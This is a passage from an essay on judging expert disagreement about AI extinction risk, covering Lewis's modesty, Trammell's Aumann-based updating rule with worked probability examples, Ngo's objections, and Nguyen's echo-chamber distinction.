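Lewis accepts results of this kind. He gives theism a probability of about 10%, the resurrection of Jesus 0.5%, cold fusion one in 100,000 and extrasensory perception one in a million. To get theism down to 10%, he mostly ignores the billions of believers, because they did not form their beliefs independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion, because people who already believe in God are more likely to enter that field. His method was meant to spare him from judging the question himself, but it depends on his judgements about dependence and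 selection. Lewis concedes this, and says that working out who influenced whom can come close to assessing the arguments directly.

Strong modesty also seems self-defeating. Lewis admits that most epistemologists reject it, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, a solution he calls inelegant.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about where particular institutions are likely to fail and check the conclusions against observation. He thinks someone could reasonably conclude that they know a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan's. This method suits monetary policy because inflation and employment figures come out every month. Someone who uses it to override the majority on extinction risk can't do most of that checking.

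### Trammell's rule

The economist Philip Trammell proposes a rule that lies between treating everyone's opinion equally and trusting one's own group. He starts from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and both facts are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then it can't also be common knowledge that their probabilities for some event differ. Each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and adjust until their estimates matched.

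An open disagreement therefore can't come only from one side knowing more. Trammell's example is the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg about AI risk. Zuckerberg can see that someone who has studied the arguments for decades is very worried, and he still isn't. He must think that something other than knowledge explains Yudkowsky's worry. That opinion is evidence too, though Yudkowsky's supporters sometimes say Zuckerberg's view doesn't matter because he hasn't studied the arguments. Similarly, Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments for Sikhism best, yet few people would ignore everyone else's lack of interest in it.

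Part of any open disagreement comes from different priors or ways of reasoning, and Trammell thinks nobody knows how to settle that part. Another part may come from different information, which an outsider can learn from. He concludes that a person should move towards a group's unusual view if it owes more to learning than others would guess at first glance, and away from it if it owes less. For instance, he thinks effective altruists give unusually low estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change because they have thought harder about such risks, so an outsider who knows this should move towards their estimates.

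In his worked example, half the population are sceptics, who start with a probability of 1/3 for some event, and half are enthusiasts, who start with 1/2. One member, A, does some research. Everyone knows that the research had a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. A then announces a probability of 1/2.

Two histories could lead to that announcement. A may be a sceptic whose research justified an increase (1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2), which had a probability of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, or an enthusiast whose research showed nothing, which had a probability of 1/2 × 8/10 = 8/20. People who know only the announcement therefore think there is a 1/9 chance that A found something, and they raise their own probabilities by 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54. Sceptics go from 18/54 to 19/54 and enthusiasts from 27/54 to 28/54. An onlooker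 who has followed A's career can update more accurately, because they know whether A started as a sceptic or an enthusiast.

| What the onlooker knows about A | Onlooker who began at 1/3 | Onlooker who began at 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that A now says 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| A was a sceptic and the research changed A's mind | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| A was an enthusiast and the research showed nothing | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) |

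So the onlooker can reasonably hold a much higher probability than most sceptics in the population without claiming to be cleverer or have a better prior. If ten more sceptics moved to 1/2 because they read A's results, the onlooker should still add 1/6 only once.

Learning that A really found something raises a sceptical onlooker's probability by 15 percentage points compared with knowing only the announcement. Learning that A was an enthusiast all along lowers it by just two points, because everyone already thought that was the likely explanation. An outsider who has always assumed that AI safety attracts natural worriers should therefore barely react to proof of it. Such proof also only returns the onlooker's probability to its level before the announcement, and never lowers it further.

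The rule works only if the group's history is hard for others to learn, since otherwise they would already have allowed for it. Trammell applies this to the idea that AI will cause explosive economic growth. Investors have strong reasons to find out why some people believe it, so if most investors still don't, the disagreement probably doesn't come from a difference in information. The same caution now applies to AI risk, since anybody can read how the best-known people warning about it came to their views. Trammell also expects people who know a group well to disagree about where its beliefs came from, so two careful readers could apply his rule and revise their views in opposite directions.

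Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised two objections in the comments. He argued that effective altruists have always been temperamentally open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that more and more of those possibilities have come true. A view they held from the start would then deserve more trust, not less. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the same track record, so a group that gives itself extra credit for that record must explain why everyone else gives the record too little.

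Ngo's other objection was that blended probabilities mislead people who use them to make decisions. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. Multiplying the average probability (50%) by the average payoff ($550) values the plan at $275, but averaging the two expected values ($900 and $10) values it at $455. Trammell answered that this is an ordinary feature of probability. Someone digging up a buried object that may be a treasure chest or a boulder might think the chest would be easier to lift as well as more valuable. They would simply multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of lifting it if it is, and by the treasure's value.

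Trammell is right that probability theory gives the correct answer of $455, as long as the calculation keeps the two views of the world separate. But Ngo has identified a mistake that people could easily make with pooled estimates of AI risk. Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to a worried estimate of 25% and a sceptical one of 0.38%, and a safety programme would remove a fifth of the risk if the worried camp is right and none if the sceptics are. The average risk is 12.7% and the average reduction is a tenth, so multiplying them gives an apparent benefit of 1.3 percentage points. Taking the two cases separately gives half of a fifth of 25%, or 2.5 points, so a single pooled number is not enough to base a decision on.

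### Asking both camps the same questions

Trammell's rule depends on how a camp came by its view, and an outsider can investigate that for worried and sceptical camps alike.

When members of a camp change their minds, it is a sign that the camp is learning. Grace and Gowers became more worried, while several worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates. The sceptics there hardly changed theirs, though superforecasters have since considerably raised their expectations of AI's impact. Both camps seem willing to change their views, but neither has much changed its estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

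Outsiders can easily overcount converts, however, because people who study a subject and aren't persuaded that it matters tend to leave the field. Outsiders hear from those who stayed, but would also need to know how many people looked into AI risk and went back to their old jobs.

Each camp listens to its critics to some extent. Sempere and Lewis both belonged to the communities they criticised, and Sempere's commenters thanked him as well as arguing with him. One of them quoted Katja Grace's suspicion that people who think about AI risk treat every nonzero force as unlimited. But Sempere also felt pressure in his own circle to accept Nate Soares's argument against breaking the risk into several steps, a method that tends to give lower estimates. He would have preferred to give some weight to both the argument and the method. On the sceptical side, Narayanan and Kapoor thank Ezra Karger,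 an organiser of the 2022 tournament, for his comments, and refer readers to an essay defending probabilities for unique events. They were less open-minded in choosing to leave out the reasons for underestimation.

If people outside a camp keep arriving at its view, the view probably doesn't depend on one circle of friends. Mathematicians such as Tsimerman have recently joined the worried camp, while another mathematician, Sergiu Klainerman, doubts the predictions of doom. Sempere's fellow forecasters mention neuroscientists who think current methods can't produce the relevant abilities, engineers who think progress is slow, and policy specialists who expect AI to be safe by default. These sceptics reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so their errors are less likely to coincide. The forecasters admit that each reason might look weak if the person who holds it had to defend it,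 since nobody has spent years improving it. AI progress since 2023 has also weakened the engineers' reason.

Lewis suggests watching which way opinions shift when two groups of experts talk. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that no bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and Manhattan Project physicists would have said the opposite. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could still ask whether the explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists, or what a government did after hearing both groups. In the two direct tests for AI so far, the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration, opinions barely shifted in either direction.

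The last check is whether members distrust outsiders by default. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, people haven't heard the other side, often by accident, and hearing it can be enough to change their minds. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust anyone who disagrees, and membership requires beliefs that support that distrust. Contact with critics can then strengthen the group. If a leader has predicted that outsiders will call the group mad, each outsider who does so confirms the prediction.

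Nguyen's bubbles are also circular in a way that members easily overlook. Someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted friends because they believe in it too shouldn't become more confident because they agree, even if each friend reached the belief alone. Nguyen accepts Coady and Lackey's point that followers can add evidence when they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust, but agreement with one's own conclusion is a bad reason.

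Neither camp as a whole seems to be an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition, because the two sides in the 2023 collaboration came to understand each other well. But each has some of the habits of one. Some people worried about AI dismiss every critic as someone who hasn't read enough, and treat continued disagreement as proof of ignorance. Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, who had since left, as saying that its workshops had a partly hidden aim of making people scared about AI. A commenter who had attended two of them saw nothing dishonest. On the other side, Shendruk tells readers that when AI insiders warn of extinction, it is a safe bet that somebody benefits from the hype. A reader who accepts this will take each new warning as more hype, even one from a researcher who resigned to give it.

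A group can protect itself from criticism by accusing its critics of groupthink. Nguyen points out that conspiracy theories often treat independent critics as if they all took their views from a single source, as climate change deniers do with climate scientists. Treating separate opinions as copies is as much a mistake as the reverse, which Enke and Zimmermann's participants made. Anyone who says that all the worried researchers got their views from Yudkowsky, or that all the sceptics are repeating what the industry wants to hear, should have to show who learned what from whom before anybody discounts those researchers' or sceptics' opinions.
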